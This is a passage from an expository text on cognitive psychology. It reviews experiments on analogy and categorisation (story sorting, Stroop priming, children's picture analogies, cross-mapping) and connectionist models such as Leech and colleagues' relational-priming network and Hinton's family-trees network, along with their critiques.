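| Objects only | A teacher asks the principal when her rise is due. He replies that the governors decide. | Characters |

The participants read each set several times and then sorted the stories into the categories that seemed most natural to them, using anywhere from one to six groups. Someone sorting by characters would group the four stories about teachers and professors, and the two about sailors. Someone sorting by causes would group the first three stories, because in each a refusal leads to revenge, and would pair the two in which the violence comes first.

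In 79.5 per cent of the 200 sortings, people grouped the stories by cause in exactly this way and left the objects-only story on its own. Six stories can be divided in 203 ways, so random sorting would almost never produce a figure this high. In 5 per cent, the stories in each group shared only characters and objects, and in 4 per cent they shared only simple events. Another 8 per cent followed causal structure but left the base story on its own, and the remaining 3.5 per cent had no clear basis.

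Gentner and colleagues gave the base stories details that no other story in the set contained. In one, for example, Mrs Jackson goes to a bar and gets drunk after the fire. Ramscar and Pain removed these details from 13 of the 20 sets and kept them in seven. People put the base story on its own in 20 per cent of their sortings of those seven sets, but only once in their sortings of the other 13. Most of these cases came from sets where the added detail was a higher-order relation, so an extra cause was sometimes enough to separate a story from one with nearly the same characters and plot.

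The result is striking, but it comes from 20 people in one department, and students of artificial intelligence may be unusually ready to look for abstract structure. The materials also favour sorting by plot, because nobody has an established category for the tale of Mrs Jackson, and a reader describing what kind of story it is will naturally mention revenge. The instructions did not specify a criterion for sorting, and one participant, whose groupings looked odd, explained that she had tried a different approach with each set.

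A critic could also reply that people merely formed categories of analogies, grouping stories after noticing that they were analogous. Ramscar and Pain answer that structure would still determine what went into each category. That is true, but the critic's point weakens the case for a common process. If people can first find an analogy and then use it to form a group, these are different tasks even though the same information guides both. Ramscar and Pain themselves doubt that categorisation is a single process. They suggest that what psychologists call analogy accounts for an important part of it, but they do not claim that the two are identical.

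### Pots, walls and remembered examples

In *Analogy As A Sub-Process of Categorisation*, the Edinburgh group (Darrington, Lingstadt and Ramscar, 1998) accept that the first study gives little evidence about categorisation beyond stories. To address this, they wrote eight sets of "Karla the Pot" descriptions, about objects that already have familiar categories. In one set, the Karla is a cooking pot with a layer that holds water, which stops food from burning over a fierce fire. The Valkri is a frying pan that works in the same way. The Vubu is a city wall with liquid pumped through it to keep the people inside cool. The set also describes a pan with a handle that suits small hands, and a wall with gates that frail people can open.

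Twenty students sorted the descriptions by what fitted together most naturally. In 70 per cent of the 160 sortings, they grouped the water-cooled pot and pan with the water-cooled wall, or made the equivalent choice for another set. Only 2.5 per cent followed the ordinary categories, with cooking utensils in one group and walls in the other.

This extends the finding to objects, although most of each short description explained how the object worked, which directed attention there. The students who grouped a pot with a wall would surely have left the wall out if the experimenters had asked which of the things were cooking utensils. People can both apply familiar categories and create new ones for the occasion, and free sorting mostly measures their ability to create new ones.

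In another follow-up, reported in *Examples And Generalisations*, Ramscar, Pain and colleagues (1998) tested what people had stored. Participants had named each of their groups in the original experiment. After a break that included 20 minutes of looking up postcodes, the experimenters showed them some of these names and asked them to write down what they remembered of each story. If people had stored a summary of the category, the experimenters expected them to best remember the features of the literally similar story, which had most in common with the other two. Instead, across 70 attempts at recall, the best-remembered story was the base in 37 per cent of cases, the literally similar story in 33 per cent and the analogue in 30 per cent. Each person usually remembered one story clearly and the others less well. When that story was the base, the next best remembered was usually the one with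 similar characters, not the analogue.

People who had sorted by causes seem to have stored the individual stories under a label, much as an exemplar model would, and then used resemblances between characters to get from one story to the next. The evidence for stored examples is suggestive at best, because asking about each story encourages people to remember stories one at a time, as Ramscar and colleagues themselves point out. But the contrast between sorting and remembering fits the 1993 results well.

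The group's conclusions vary in strength. Darrington and colleagues call analogy a sub-process of categorisation, whereas Ramscar, Darrington and colleagues (1998), in *Categorisation*, treat the two as manifestations of one underlying process. The sorting experiments fit both views, as well as a third in which analogy and categorisation are two processes that draw on the same knowledge of causes.

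### The same words under two instructions

An experimenter can test whether analogy and categorisation involve different processes by keeping the materials the same and changing only the task. The psychologist Adam Green and his colleagues did this at Dartmouth College in 2006. They showed 36 students sets of four words, such as *gun, bullet, bow, arrow*. All the students first checked that the words in each pair had an ordinary connection, as *gun* and *bullet* do, and *bow* and *arrow*. Half the students then judged whether the two pairs formed an analogy. The other half judged whether the matching words belonged to the same categories. For example, a gun and a bow are both weapons, and a bullet and an arrow are both projectiles.

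As soon as a student answered, a single word appeared in coloured letters, and the student had to name the colour. This is a variant of the Stroop task, which relies on adults finding it hard not to read. If someone has just been thinking about weapons, the word "weapon" is harder to ignore, and naming its colour takes longer. A slow response therefore suggests that the idea was already active, which psychologists call priming. The coloured word could refer to a category in the set ("weapon"), to the relation that made the set an analogy ("shoot"), or to something unrelated to the set.

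| Coloured word | Response time after analogy judgements | Response time after category judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 741 ms | 746 ms |
| Category, e.g. "weapon" | 816 ms | 818 ms |
| Relation, e.g. "shoot" | 909 ms | 744 ms |

Category words slowed both groups by a little over 70 milliseconds. Relation words slowed the analogy group by 168 milliseconds but did not slow the category group. The reported t values correspond to effects of 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations for category words within each group, and about 1.3 standard deviations for the difference between the groups on relation words. Judging an analogy thus activated the categories as strongly as judging the categories did, but it also activated the relations, which categorising did not.

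Simple association between words is an unlikely explanation, since both groups had just read "gun" and "bullet". Both groups had also checked that the words in each pair were related. Only the analogy group also compared the relation in one pair with the relation in the other, so this comparison is the best candidate for what makes analogy different. A less interesting possibility is that the category group did think of shooting, but the idea faded while they went on to the categories. Each group had only 18 people, and each person saw only eight relation words, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

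In every analogy, the matching words belonged to the same ordinary category, as gun and bow do, so the results for category words can't show whether people lined up those two as weapons or as things that launch other things. For the sun and the nucleus, only the second kind of category, based on what things do, would help. Green, Fugelsang and colleagues (2008), in *The Micro-Category account of analogy*, pursue the idea that people use categories to line up the terms of an analogy.

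Brain imaging also shows partial overlap. Green, Fugelsang and colleagues (2006), in *Frontopolar cortex mediates abstract integration in analogy*, found that sets of four words that formed an analogy activated an area at the very front of the brain that other sets did not. Elsewhere in the brain, the analogy task and the category task activated almost the same regions.

### Categories that depend on relations

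Much of the disagreement comes from treating all categories as if they were like *dog*, whose members share many visible attributes. In *The Development of Relational Category Knowledge*, Gentner (2005) describes relational categories, whose members belong together because of their relation to something else, as with *predator* and *gift*, or because of relations among their parts, as with *robbery*. Gentner and Kenneth Kurtz also discuss *barrier*. A fence, a mountain range and a lack of money have almost no visible attributes in common, but all can be barriers because each stands between someone and something they want to reach.

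One of Gentner's examples is *central force system*, a category that includes both the solar system and Rutherford's atom. Someone who knows this category can classify the atom as a member, while someone who doesn't can compare the atom with the solar system and perhaps form the category that way. Whether the atom and the solar system belong to different categories therefore depends on which categories a person already has. This makes the Edinburgh sorting results look less surprising, because the participants had formed relational categories, such as acts of revenge against a selfish boss, and needed to match relations to do it.

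Gentner's side of the debate has moved closer to Ramscar and Pain's view of the process. Gentner and Markman (1997) argue that people draw analogies and recognise everyday similarities in the same way, by aligning the structure of one thing with the structure of another. On this view, people use the same process to see that two dogs are alike as to see that an atom is like a solar system, and only what matches is different.

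In 1990 the psychologists Sam Glucksberg and Boaz Keysar went further for metaphor, arguing that people understand a metaphor as a statement that something belongs to a class. In "my job is a jail", the word "jail" stands for a wider class of confining, unpleasant situations, of which actual jails are a typical example. The sentence puts the job in that class. This explains why it makes little sense in reverse, because "my jail is a job" puts jails in the wrong class. Ramscar and Pain reply that the theory explains metaphor by categorisation, which nobody can yet explain. Brian Bowdle and Gentner later proposed a compromise, in which people treat a metaphor as a comparison when it is new and as a category once it becomes familiar.

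Suzuki, in *Justification of Analogy by Abstraction*, applies the class idea to analogy in general. He observed that university students often reasoned about electric circuits as if liquid were flowing round them, although few could have seen water pumped round a closed loop, let alone one with two pumps. When he asked about heat, many switched easily from liquid to colliding particles or people. Suzuki concludes that they were using an abstract category, a *flowing system*, with something that flows, a path and a force. The observations were informal, and a student might also combine memories of taps, pipes and crowds. Still, an apparent analogy between two cases may be the use of a general idea that the person already had.

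A computer model shows that learning categories from examples and matching relations can be parts of one system. *Building BRIDGES*, a thesis from the University of Texas, describes a model that stores examples, like an exemplar model, but compares them by analogy. It learns from its errors which correspondences to attend to, and can learn relational categories that comparing attributes would miss. Like SME, though, it works with structured descriptions of its examples.

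### Which human behaviour to compare a machine with

People use relations to categorise and categories to draw analogies, so a machine could be reasoning by analogy even if it uses the same process to classify. But successful classification is weak evidence of reasoning by analogy unless the categories are relational. A program may need only attributes to recognise dogs, but it is much more likely to be using relations if it can recognise new barriers that look nothing like those in its training.

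A comparison with people also has to name the task, because people match the same stories very differently in different tasks. Suppose a program reads the story of Mrs Jackson and picks the other teacher as the closest match, ignoring the vengeful sailor. People rarely made that choice when sorting the stories, but it is much like what they do in a test of spontaneous reminding. *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) confirms that surface similarities such as characters and settings drive most remindings, although people do sometimes think of a relational match unprompted.

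Human scores vary even on a single task. In Gentner and colleagues' three reminding experiments from 1993, analogous stories brought the original to mind 44, 12 and 7 per cent of the time. Hints also affect the score. In studies by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, cited by Gentner and colleagues, about 10 per cent of people normally solved a difficult medical problem, about 30 per cent did so after reading an analogous military story, and about 75 per cent did so when told that the story might help. A researcher who gives a program both situations and asks it to compare them should judge it against the human results for comparing, not the much lower ones for remembering.

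What people do before a test can also change their answers. *Effects of generating versus evaluating distant analogies on subsequent relational integration* (2026) discusses evidence that a task requiring attention to relations can make people temporarily more likely to notice relations in an unrelated task. A program given several worked analogies before a test has been similarly prompted to use relations, so the people it is compared with should see the same analogies first.

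The fairest human standard for testing whether a system *can* match relations is the performance of people who see both situations at once and have been told to match relations. People do well under these conditions, so a machine's failure would suggest that it lacks an ability people have. A free sorting task is better for finding out which kind of similarity a system prefers when nobody has told it what to look for. For that task, the 79.5 per cent from Edinburgh is a useful figure for stories of that kind, but it is not a general measure of how people categorise.

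## Setting the relation against surface resemblance

A child looks at pictures of a loaf of bread, a sliced loaf and a lemon, and has to choose the picture that completes the set. If she picks a sliced lemon, she may have worked out what happened to the bread and applied it to the lemon. Or she may have picked it because it looks like a lemon. How much the experimenter can learn from her answer depends on which other pictures she could have chosen.

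### The picture task

The psychologists Usha Goswami and Ann Brown devised this task in 1989 for children aged three to nine. Every problem has the form "a is to b as c is to what?", and the relation is a familiar kind of change, such as cutting, melting or burning. In *Analogy as relational priming* (2008), Leech, Mareschal and Cooper describe a version with four possible answers to "bread is to cut bread as lemon is to what?"

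| Picture | Relation to the problem | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cut lemon | Right object, right change | The child applied the change in the bread to the lemon. |
| Cut cake | Wrong object, right change | The child noticed the cutting but did not apply it to the lemon. |
| Squeezed lemon | Right object, wrong change | The child knows that things happen to lemons but ignored what happened to the bread. |
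| Yellow balloon | Looks like the lemon | The child went by surface similarity. |

A single wrong answer can still have more than one explanation. A squeezed lemon looks a bit like a whole one, and cut cake looks like cut bread, so a child who chooses either one may also be matching by appearance. The pattern of errors over many problems is more informative than any single error.

In the 1970s, Jean Piaget gave similar picture problems to children aged 5 to 12 and found little sign of analogical reasoning. Critics replied that he had not considered whether the children knew the relations. A child who has never seen anything melt cannot use melting in an analogy, even if she is good at analogies. Goswami and Brown therefore chose changes that young children understood, and separately asked which object had caused each change, such as a knife for cutting. Even the youngest children solved some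 of the analogies, and children who knew more about the causes tended to solve more. Tests of machines need the same check, because a researcher may otherwise mistake missing knowledge for an inability to match relations.

The picture task has one serious flaw, which is that a child could choose correctly without thinking about how the two pictures of bread are related. Only the correct picture resembles both the lemon, in being a lemon, and the cut bread, in being cut. The child could therefore find it by looking for the picture that has most in common with the ones already on the table.

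### Making looks point to the wrong answer

Cross-mapping closes this gap by giving the look-alike object a different role. Suppose one row has circles 2, 3 and 4 centimetres wide, and a row below it has circles 3, 4 and 5 centimetres wide. The experimenter points to the 3-centimetre circle in the top row and asks which circle below goes with it. The bottom row has an identical circle, but it is the smallest there. The circle with the same role is the middle one, which is 4 centimetres wide. Adding up resemblances therefore leads to the wrong answer, as it would for someone who has watched cats chase mice and then sees a mouse chase a cat.

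The test also needs ordinary items, in which the identical circle is the right answer. Without them, a system could do well by learning to avoid whatever looks the same. Having three circles in each row also helps, because a system that merely avoided the identical one would still have to guess between the other two.

Children's success on cross-mapped items depends a good deal on the materials. Goswami found that three-year-olds could solve simple ones based on relative size, like the circles, whereas richly detailed objects seem to delay success. Learning suitable words for the relations also helps. Gentner and her colleagues found that three-year-olds who had learned them could solve cross-mapped problems that children normally solve only at five or older.

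A child who understands the relation can still get a cross-mapped item wrong. Leonidas Doumas and Lindsey Richland describe a 2006 study that Richland ran with other colleagues, in which children matched scenes such as a dog chasing a cat and a boy chasing a girl. Three- and four-year-olds identified the main relation in the pictures with 90 per cent accuracy. They did well on simple matches, but much worse when the second scene contained a look-alike object or when they had to track two relations at once, as in a dog chasing a cat that is chasing a mouse. They knew the relations but had trouble ignoring the look-alike or keeping both relations in mind.

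### The relational shift

As children get older, they rely less on surface similarity and more on relations, a change Gentner calls the relational shift. In 1998 Mary Jo Rattermann and Gentner repeated Goswami and Brown's task, paying closer attention to how much the objects looked alike. Four-year-olds answered correctly 35 per cent of the time and five-year-olds 67 per cent. Look-alike errors, such as choosing the balloon, fell from 22 per cent at age four to 3 per cent at age five. Leech, Mareschal and Cooper report in *A Connectionist Account of Analogical Development* (2003) that six-year-olds solved nearly all of the problems.

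Four-year-olds chose the right object with the wrong change, such as the squeezed lemon, 35 per cent of the time, as often as they chose correctly. So they picked the right object in a changed state in 70 per cent of their answers, but did no better than chance at picking the right change. Five-year-olds picked the right object in a changed state 95 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of those choices had the right change. A child can therefore resist the balloon without using the relation. A test that offered only the cut lemon and the balloon would have made the four-year-olds look much better at using the relation than they were.

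Psychologists explain the shift in several ways. Gentner and her colleagues propose that children come to describe relations more abstractly, much as SME can match *louder* with *bigger* once both are rewritten with *greater*. Goswami thinks children can use any relation as soon as they know it well, so the shift reflects only their growing knowledge. Graeme Halford emphasises how many relations a child can handle at once. The 2006 study suggests that knowledge isn't the whole explanation, since the children knew the relations and still failed. But the effect of teaching words suggests that knowledge does matter, because a few lessons are unlikely to enlarge a three-year-old's memory.

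### A network that learned only single events

Leech, Mareschal and Cooper asked whether a neural network could solve the picture task without training on analogies. They trained it on single events, such as a knife cutting an apple.

The network has a "before" layer and an "after" layer, with a hidden layer of 40 units between them. The before layer has 40 units for the object and 4 for whatever might change it, such as the knife. The after layer has the same two groups. Activation flows both ways along every connection, so the network can infer the after state from the before state, or a missing cause from the object's two states. Activation circulates until the pattern settles.

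An object is a list of numbers standing for perceptual features, and a relation is another such list added to it. The apple and "cut" columns in this table come from Leech and colleagues, who shortened the lists to eight features for their example. The values in the bread column are made up to show the same change applied to another object.

| Feature | Apple | Cut | Cut apple | Bread | Cut bread |
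|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The network is shown only the objects before and after each event, without the "cut" column as an input, and has to learn what the cutting events have in common. There are 20 objects and four causes. Each cause changes ten of the objects and leaves the other ten unchanged. A knife, for example, changes an apple but not a rock. Half of the combinations of object and cause therefore produce no change, while each of the four changes accounts for only an eighth.

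The learning rule, contrastive Hebbian learning, compares two phases. In the minus phase, the program fixes the before layer at, say, apple and knife, and lets the network settle on its own prediction. In the plus phase, the program also fixes the after layer at the correct outcome, cut apple and knife, and only the hidden units can change. If x and y are the activations of two connected units, the weight between them changes by

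Δw = a(x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻),

where a is the learning rate, set to 0.1, and the signs show the phase. Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 0.8 in both phases, while an output unit reaches only 0.3 by itself and should be at 0.9. The weight between them rises by 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.048, and the output unit will be more active next time. When the prediction is already correct, the two phases match and nothing changes.

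If x is the same in both phases, the formula becomes a × x × (y⁺ − y⁻), which is the delta rule with y⁺ as the target. Unlike the delta rule, this rule can also train the weights leading into the hidden layer. Fixing the correct outcome on the after layer changes the hidden units' activations, and the new activations serve as the targets that the delta rule lacks.

### How the first pair affects the second

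To pose "apple is to cut apple as bread is to what?", the researchers fix apple on the before layer and cut apple on the after layer, and start the cause units at a neutral 0.5. As the network settles, it fills in the knife and its hidden layer reaches a pattern that fits a cutting event. The researchers then replace apple with bread on the before layer and leave the after layer free. The activity left in the hidden layer from the first event pushes the network towards cut bread and away from the other outcomes it has learned for bread.

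Leech and colleagues call this relational priming. In the experiment with coloured words, judging an analogy between guns and bows left the idea of shooting briefly active. Here the first pair leaves the relation active, which then affects what the network does with the next object. The network never lines up apple with bread or cut apple with cut bread.

The 360 test problems cover every combination the training allows: 20 objects, two possible changes for each, and nine other objects that could illustrate the same change. An answer counts as correct if the network's output is closer to the right pattern than to any other possible response. The network solved fewer than 20 per cent of the problems after 100 epochs, or rounds of training, and nearly all of them after 5,000. In one example, its output was closest to the unchanged apple after 100 epochs, halfway between apple and cut apple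 after 2,000, and closest to cut apple after 5,000.

The trained network might have turned every apple into a cut apple. To check, the researchers gave it "bread is to bread as apple is to what?", and it produced an ordinary apple. The last item was the same in both problems, so only the first pair could have made the difference. This control is useful for any system, although it does not show which aspect of the first pair matters.

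### The network beside the children

The table compares the children in Rattermann and Gentner's study with the network at two points in its training. The last row is what remains after the other categories.

| Answer | Age 4 | Age 5 | Network, 2,300 epochs | Network, 2,800 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35% | 67% | 39.3% | 62.5% |
| Right object, wrong change | 35% | 28% | 16.1% | 8.9% |
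| Look-alike | 22% | 3% | 22.4% | 2.5% |
| Anything else | 8% | 2% | 22.2% | 26.1% |

The match in correct answers is not very impressive, since any system that improves from 20 to nearly 100 per cent must pass through 39 and 62. The match in look-alike errors at both points is more interesting. However, the network made far fewer wrong-change errors than the children, as Leech and colleagues acknowledge, and about a quarter of its answers fell outside the listed categories. Their 2003 version came closer on wrong changes, with 23.5 per cent at the later stage, but made too many look-alike errors, with 10.7 per cent. So the fit depends on details of the model that nobody has measured in children.

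The look-alike errors of children and the network also differ somewhat. A child chooses a different object, such as a balloon, while the network returns the object it was just given, unchanged. The network does this early in training because "nothing happens" is by far the most common outcome, and so the easiest to learn. At this stage, its hidden layer gives similar patterns to events with the same object. By 5,000 epochs, it mostly groups events by cause.

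The network thus goes through something like a relational shift purely because some events occur more often than others, with no change in its machinery. This leads to the unusual prediction that children will at first overuse a relation they very often see in action, and only later learn when looks are the better guide. In their reply to critics, Leech and colleagues cite a study by John Opfer and Megan Bulloch that found shifts in both directions. Children aged three to five had to extend new information from one animal to another. Older children relied more on the relation in problems about parents and offspring, where it was the better guide, and more on looks in problems about predators and prey, where looks were the better guide. The finding fits the network, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea, which Opfer and Bulloch favour, that children learn which clues to trust.

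Labels affected the network much as they affected children. In one version, the researchers added a few units that each named a type of change, such as cutting or bruising. The period of fastest improvement then came after a median of 1,830 epochs instead of 2,665. The label for cutting always goes with cutting, so it is a more reliable cue than a knife, which can be present when nothing happens. The labels gave the network no new information, though, because the object and the cause together already determine the change.

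The network's progress also came in a jump. In a study of 80 children aged six to eight, Bettina Hosenfeld and colleagues had found that scores on geometric analogies rose suddenly, and that answers became slower and less consistent around the same time. The network improved fastest at about 2,230 epochs, took longest to settle at about 2,300, and answered repeated problems least consistently at about 2,500.

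Leech and colleagues tested cross-mapping with a smaller network that had three objects and three causes. One object, once changed, was identical to another object in its unchanged state. The network solved the ordinary analogies almost perfectly after about 6,400 epochs. It never solved the cross-mapped one before about 9,900 epochs, but almost always did by 15,000. Cross-mapped problems are harder for children too. The evidence is thin, though, because only one of the six possible analogies was cross-mapped, and the researchers repeated that same design 20 times.

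### From one relation to a whole mapping

Adults can compare situations with many objects and relations. To show how priming might extend to such comparisons, Leech and colleagues trained another network on 13 facts about the Gulf War of 1991 and the Second World War, such as "Saddam threatens Kuwait" and "Hitler threatens Poland". Each fact linked two objects by a relation, and six relations occurred in both wars.

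The network builds the comparison one step at a time. Suppose it has settled on "Saddam threatens Kuwait". A control process switches off the two objects but leaves the relation active, and the network settles on "Hitler threatens Poland". The process then switches off the relation and keeps Hitler, which leads to "Hitler is dictator of Germany". Switching off the objects again gives "Saddam is dictator of Iraq". These steps pair Saddam with Hitler, Kuwait with Poland and Iraq with Germany. On this account, people can work out a mapping after noticing an analogy, but they don't need to complete the mapping to have the analogy.

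The network supplies the associations, but the researchers supply a lot of the rest, including the choice of facts and the use of the same unit for "threatens" in both wars. The control process sits outside the network, and the paper does not explain how a child would acquire it. Leech and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration and admit that it falls well short of a full account of adult analogy.

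### What the critics said

The journal published the paper with a set of commentaries and a reply. Several critics attacked the idea that a relation is a change added to an object. Fintan Costello showed with a little algebra that it cannot work for relations that hold in both directions. Suppose "threatens" is a fixed list of numbers T. If Iraq threatens the United States and the United States threatens Iraq, then

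United States = Iraq + T and Iraq = United States + T.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Iraq = Iraq + 2T, so T must be zero, which leaves every object unchanged.

In their reply, Leech and colleagues distinguish a specific theory, in which each relation is one fixed change, from a general one, in which a relation covers many learned changes that depend on the objects and the context. The Gulf War network already works in the second way. The general theory answers Costello's proof but loses an advantage of fixed changes, which is that a network that has seen an apple cut can predict what cutting will do to bread. If "threatens" can be a different change for every pair of countries, the network can't use one pair to predict the next unless something else marks the relation as the same. In the Gulf War network, the researchers provided that marker by including a shared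 unit for "threatens".

Alexander Petrov raised a related problem. If Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Chris, then Ann is taller than both, so "taller than" leads from Ann to two people. A network that treats the relation as a change has no single answer to produce, and priming it with Ann and Beth would not lead it to produce Chris. Petrov also pointed out that the network is never given the possible answers. It produces a pattern, and the researchers find the option closest to it. People can look at the options first and adjust their idea of the relation to fit them.

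French (2008) argued in a commentary that the target helps to determine which relation matters. "Puppy is to dog as kitten is to what?" suggests offspring, so the answer is cat. "Puppy is to dog as watch is to what?" suggests clock, because a watch is a small version of a clock, not its offspring. A network that has seen only the puppy and the dog may therefore settle on the wrong relation. Leech and colleagues replied that being an offspring and being a small version overlap in meaning, so the same priming could help with both. They accepted that the network would need extra control processes for pairs whose possible relations have nothing in common, and predicted, reasonably but without supporting data, that young children would fail on these too.

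French also wanted an account of comparisons with no shared objects or relations. In his example, he compared the baseball player Ty Cobb, who answered critics by hitting a burst of home runs and then returned to his usual style, to a professor who normally writes only books, publishes a run of journal articles to prove a point, and then returns to books. Leech and colleagues think that "Cobb is to home runs as the professor is to journal articles" could work by priming once someone has supplied the background. But the hardest part is seeing that home runs and articles play the same role in the two stories, and French had already done that when he told them.

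Keith Holyoak and John Hummel, who built the LISA model, called the network's task "a glorified paired associates task". In their view, the network learns to associate apple and sliced apple with knife, and knife and bread with sliced bread, and then chains the two associations. The reply corrects one detail. The researchers never give the network a knife during the test, and the hidden layer carries the information forward. The broader description still seems about right, because the network identifies the first event as cutting and then produces the result it has learned for cutting bread.

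Holyoak and Hummel proposed two further problems and invited the network's developers to test them. The first was "sliced apple is to apple as sliced bread is to what?", which anyone who understands slicing can answer, but which reverses the order of every event in the training. The second was "apple is to knife as bread is to what?", to which they expected the network to answer "sliced bread". The reply reports no results for either. It suggests that reversed problems may be harder for children too, and that some other process may put the items into the usual order before priming begins. Both tests would have been easy to run, and the first would have given strong evidence about whether the network had learned a relation or a one-way association.

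Arthur Markman and Jeffrey Laux objected that people mainly use analogies to draw new conclusions, and that they are selective about which ones they draw. A child who thinks the earth is flat like a pancake doesn't expect it to taste good with syrup. The model has no way to draw such conclusions or withhold them. Leech and colleagues agree that it can't yet do this, and suggest that a network could learn which features and relations tend to occur together. They also accept that priming would be only one part of a larger theory.

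The last major objection concerns role binding. Opfer and Doumas (2008), in *Analogy and conceptual change in childhood*, raised it against Rogers and McClelland's network, not this one. They argue that children, unlike that network, can treat "Fido chases Felix" and "Felix chases Fido" as the same relation with the roles reversed. Doumas and Richland raised a similar objection to Leech and colleagues' network, which has no obvious way to track who kicks whom when x kicks y and y kicks z. Both commentaries recommend DORA, a model that learns roles by comparing examples and, like LISA, uses timing to bind them. Leech and colleagues reply that DORA starts out with the ability to compare and map, which is what a theory of development should explain. That is a fair criticism of DORA, but it doesn't solve the role-binding problem in their own network.

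### Whether transfer has to wait for a mapping

If people must map one situation onto another before they can transfer anything, whatever slows the mapping should also slow the transfer. Thierry Ripoll and colleagues tested this in 2003, and Leech and colleagues rely on the result. Cross-mapping slowed participants when they had to say which elements corresponded, but not when they had to transfer something from one situation to the other. This suggests that people can complete an analogy without first working out the correspondences they would report if asked.

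Failing to detect a delay is weaker evidence than detecting one would have been, because a small delay can go undetected. Anthony Greene also pointed out in his commentary that the participants knew they were completing analogies, so the transfer may have been deliberate even if the mapping was not.

Greene described an experiment on this question that he ran with William Gross. Participants learned by trial and error to choose face A over face B, B over C, and C over A, which makes a loop like rock, paper, scissors. They also learned to choose X over Y and Y over Z, from a different set of faces. When X and Z then appeared together, people who had not learned the loop chose X, as if the faces were ranked. A significant share of those who had learned the loop chose Z, which completes a second loop. This happened even among people who, when asked directly, denied that an analogy was behind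 their choice. Most participants did not realise that the pairing of X and Z was new.

Both studies are evidence against the idea that analogy always begins with a deliberate mapping, but they are not strong evidence against structure mapping as a theory of what people compute, because people could align two patterns quickly and without noticing. To apply the loop to new faces, Greene's participants had to treat X, Y and Z as filling the same places as A, B and C, whether or not they noticed. Priming a single relation, such as "choose this one over that one", would not have led them to pick Z.

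### What passing the test shows

Eric Dietrich asked in his commentary why "apple is to cut apple as bread is to cut bread" is an analogy rather than a simple categorisation. The network could be recognising the first event as a case of cutting, much as a child recognises an unusual dog as a dog. The research on relational categories suggests that the comparison can be both. *Cutting* is a category of events defined by a relation, and someone who uses it to get from apples to bread has transferred that relation. By the relational definition, the network therefore solves analogies for the four changes and twenty objects it covers.

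Under the mechanistic definition, however, the network is not reasoning by analogy, because it builds no mapping and does not bind roles. Petrov thought the paper's most valuable lesson was that if a model can solve problems of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" without being able to map, then solving them does not show that a child, an ape or a machine can map.

An even simpler program would pass, one that stores every training event as a pair of patterns, before and after. Given apple, cut apple and bread, it subtracts apple from cut apple to get the change, finds the stored bread event with the most similar change, and returns the outcome. This program would solve all 360 problems, answer the bread-to-bread control correctly and ignore look-alikes. It is a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares changes instead of appearances. A good score on the picture task, with proper controls,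 therefore shows that a system's answers depend on how the first two items are related and not just on what the last one looks like. It does not show that the system can work out anything it has not stored. The program would have no answer for an object that is never cut in its stored events, and none of the 360 problems includes such an object.

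## Carrying a fact from one situation to another

The network that solved the picture task only had to produce outcomes it had already learned, such as cut bread. In a more demanding test, the researcher teaches a system about two situations with matching relations but omits one fact about the second, then asks for that fact. A system that answers correctly may have carried the fact over from the first situation. But it may also have worked out the answer from the second situation alone, or copied the answer to a similar question, so the test needs controls.

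### Hinton's two families

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) used two family trees, one English and one Italian. Each has 12 people in three generations, and the trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Colin, the son of Victoria and James, corresponds to Alfonso, the son of Lucia and Marco. Twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, give 104 facts across the two trees. Hinton trained a network on 100 of them and tested it on the other four.

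The network receives a person and a relationship and has to output everyone who completes the fact. Given "Colin" and "aunt", for example, it should switch on the output units for both of Colin's aunts. The diagram shows the number of units in each layer.

```
person (24)       ->  6 \
                          ->  12  ->  6  ->  person (24)
relationship (12) ->  6 /
```

Each person has a separate input unit, so the input doesn't show that Colin resembles Alfonso, or even his own sister Charlotte. But the next layer has only six units for all 24 people, which favors representing them by features that several people share.

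After 1,500 passes through the training facts, one of the six units mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Most of the others ignored nationality, so counterparts such as Colin and Alfonso had very similar patterns. One unit coded generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle generation, and another coded the branch of the family. The training facts never mention generation or branch. None of these six units coded the sex of the person in the question, probably because the relationship word alone determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman). One of the six relationship units coded the sex of the answer.

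The later layers combine these features. In an example from University of Toronto lecture slides, if the person belongs to the third generation and the relationship is to someone one generation older, the answer belongs to the second. Similar inferences about branch, sex and nationality narrow the answer further. The same inferences work for both families, so training on Italian facts can improve the answers about English people.

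Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights. It got all four test facts right in one run and three in the other, far better than guessing among 24 people. Simple associations between inputs and outputs could not explain this, because the person in a test question had appeared in training with other answers but never with the correct one. Counting those pairings would have favoured the wrong people. The network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family, which suggests that it used some of the same connections for both families.

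However, the test does not show that the answers came from the other family. Suppose the missing fact is who Colin's aunts are. Charlotte has the same aunts, uncles and parents, so a network trained on the English family alone could give the two children similar patterns and answer for Colin as it does for Charlotte. Varona-Moya and Cobos (2012), in *Analogical Inferences in the Family Trees Task*, criticise the original study for using unsuitable test items and for lacking a control condition to show that the network had drawn an analogy. In their own study, they changed the test items, added a control condition, and found stronger evidence for Hinton's conclusion.

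### Who walks the Solids' dog?

*An Emergent Approach to Analogical Inference* (Thibodeau, Flusberg and colleagues, 2013) used smaller families and many more controls. The Stripes and the Solids each have a mother, a father, a daughter, a son and a dog. The training facts cover names, categories such as "parent", appearance, family relationships and who owns the dog. The network also learns who walks the Stripes' dog, but not who walks the Solids'.

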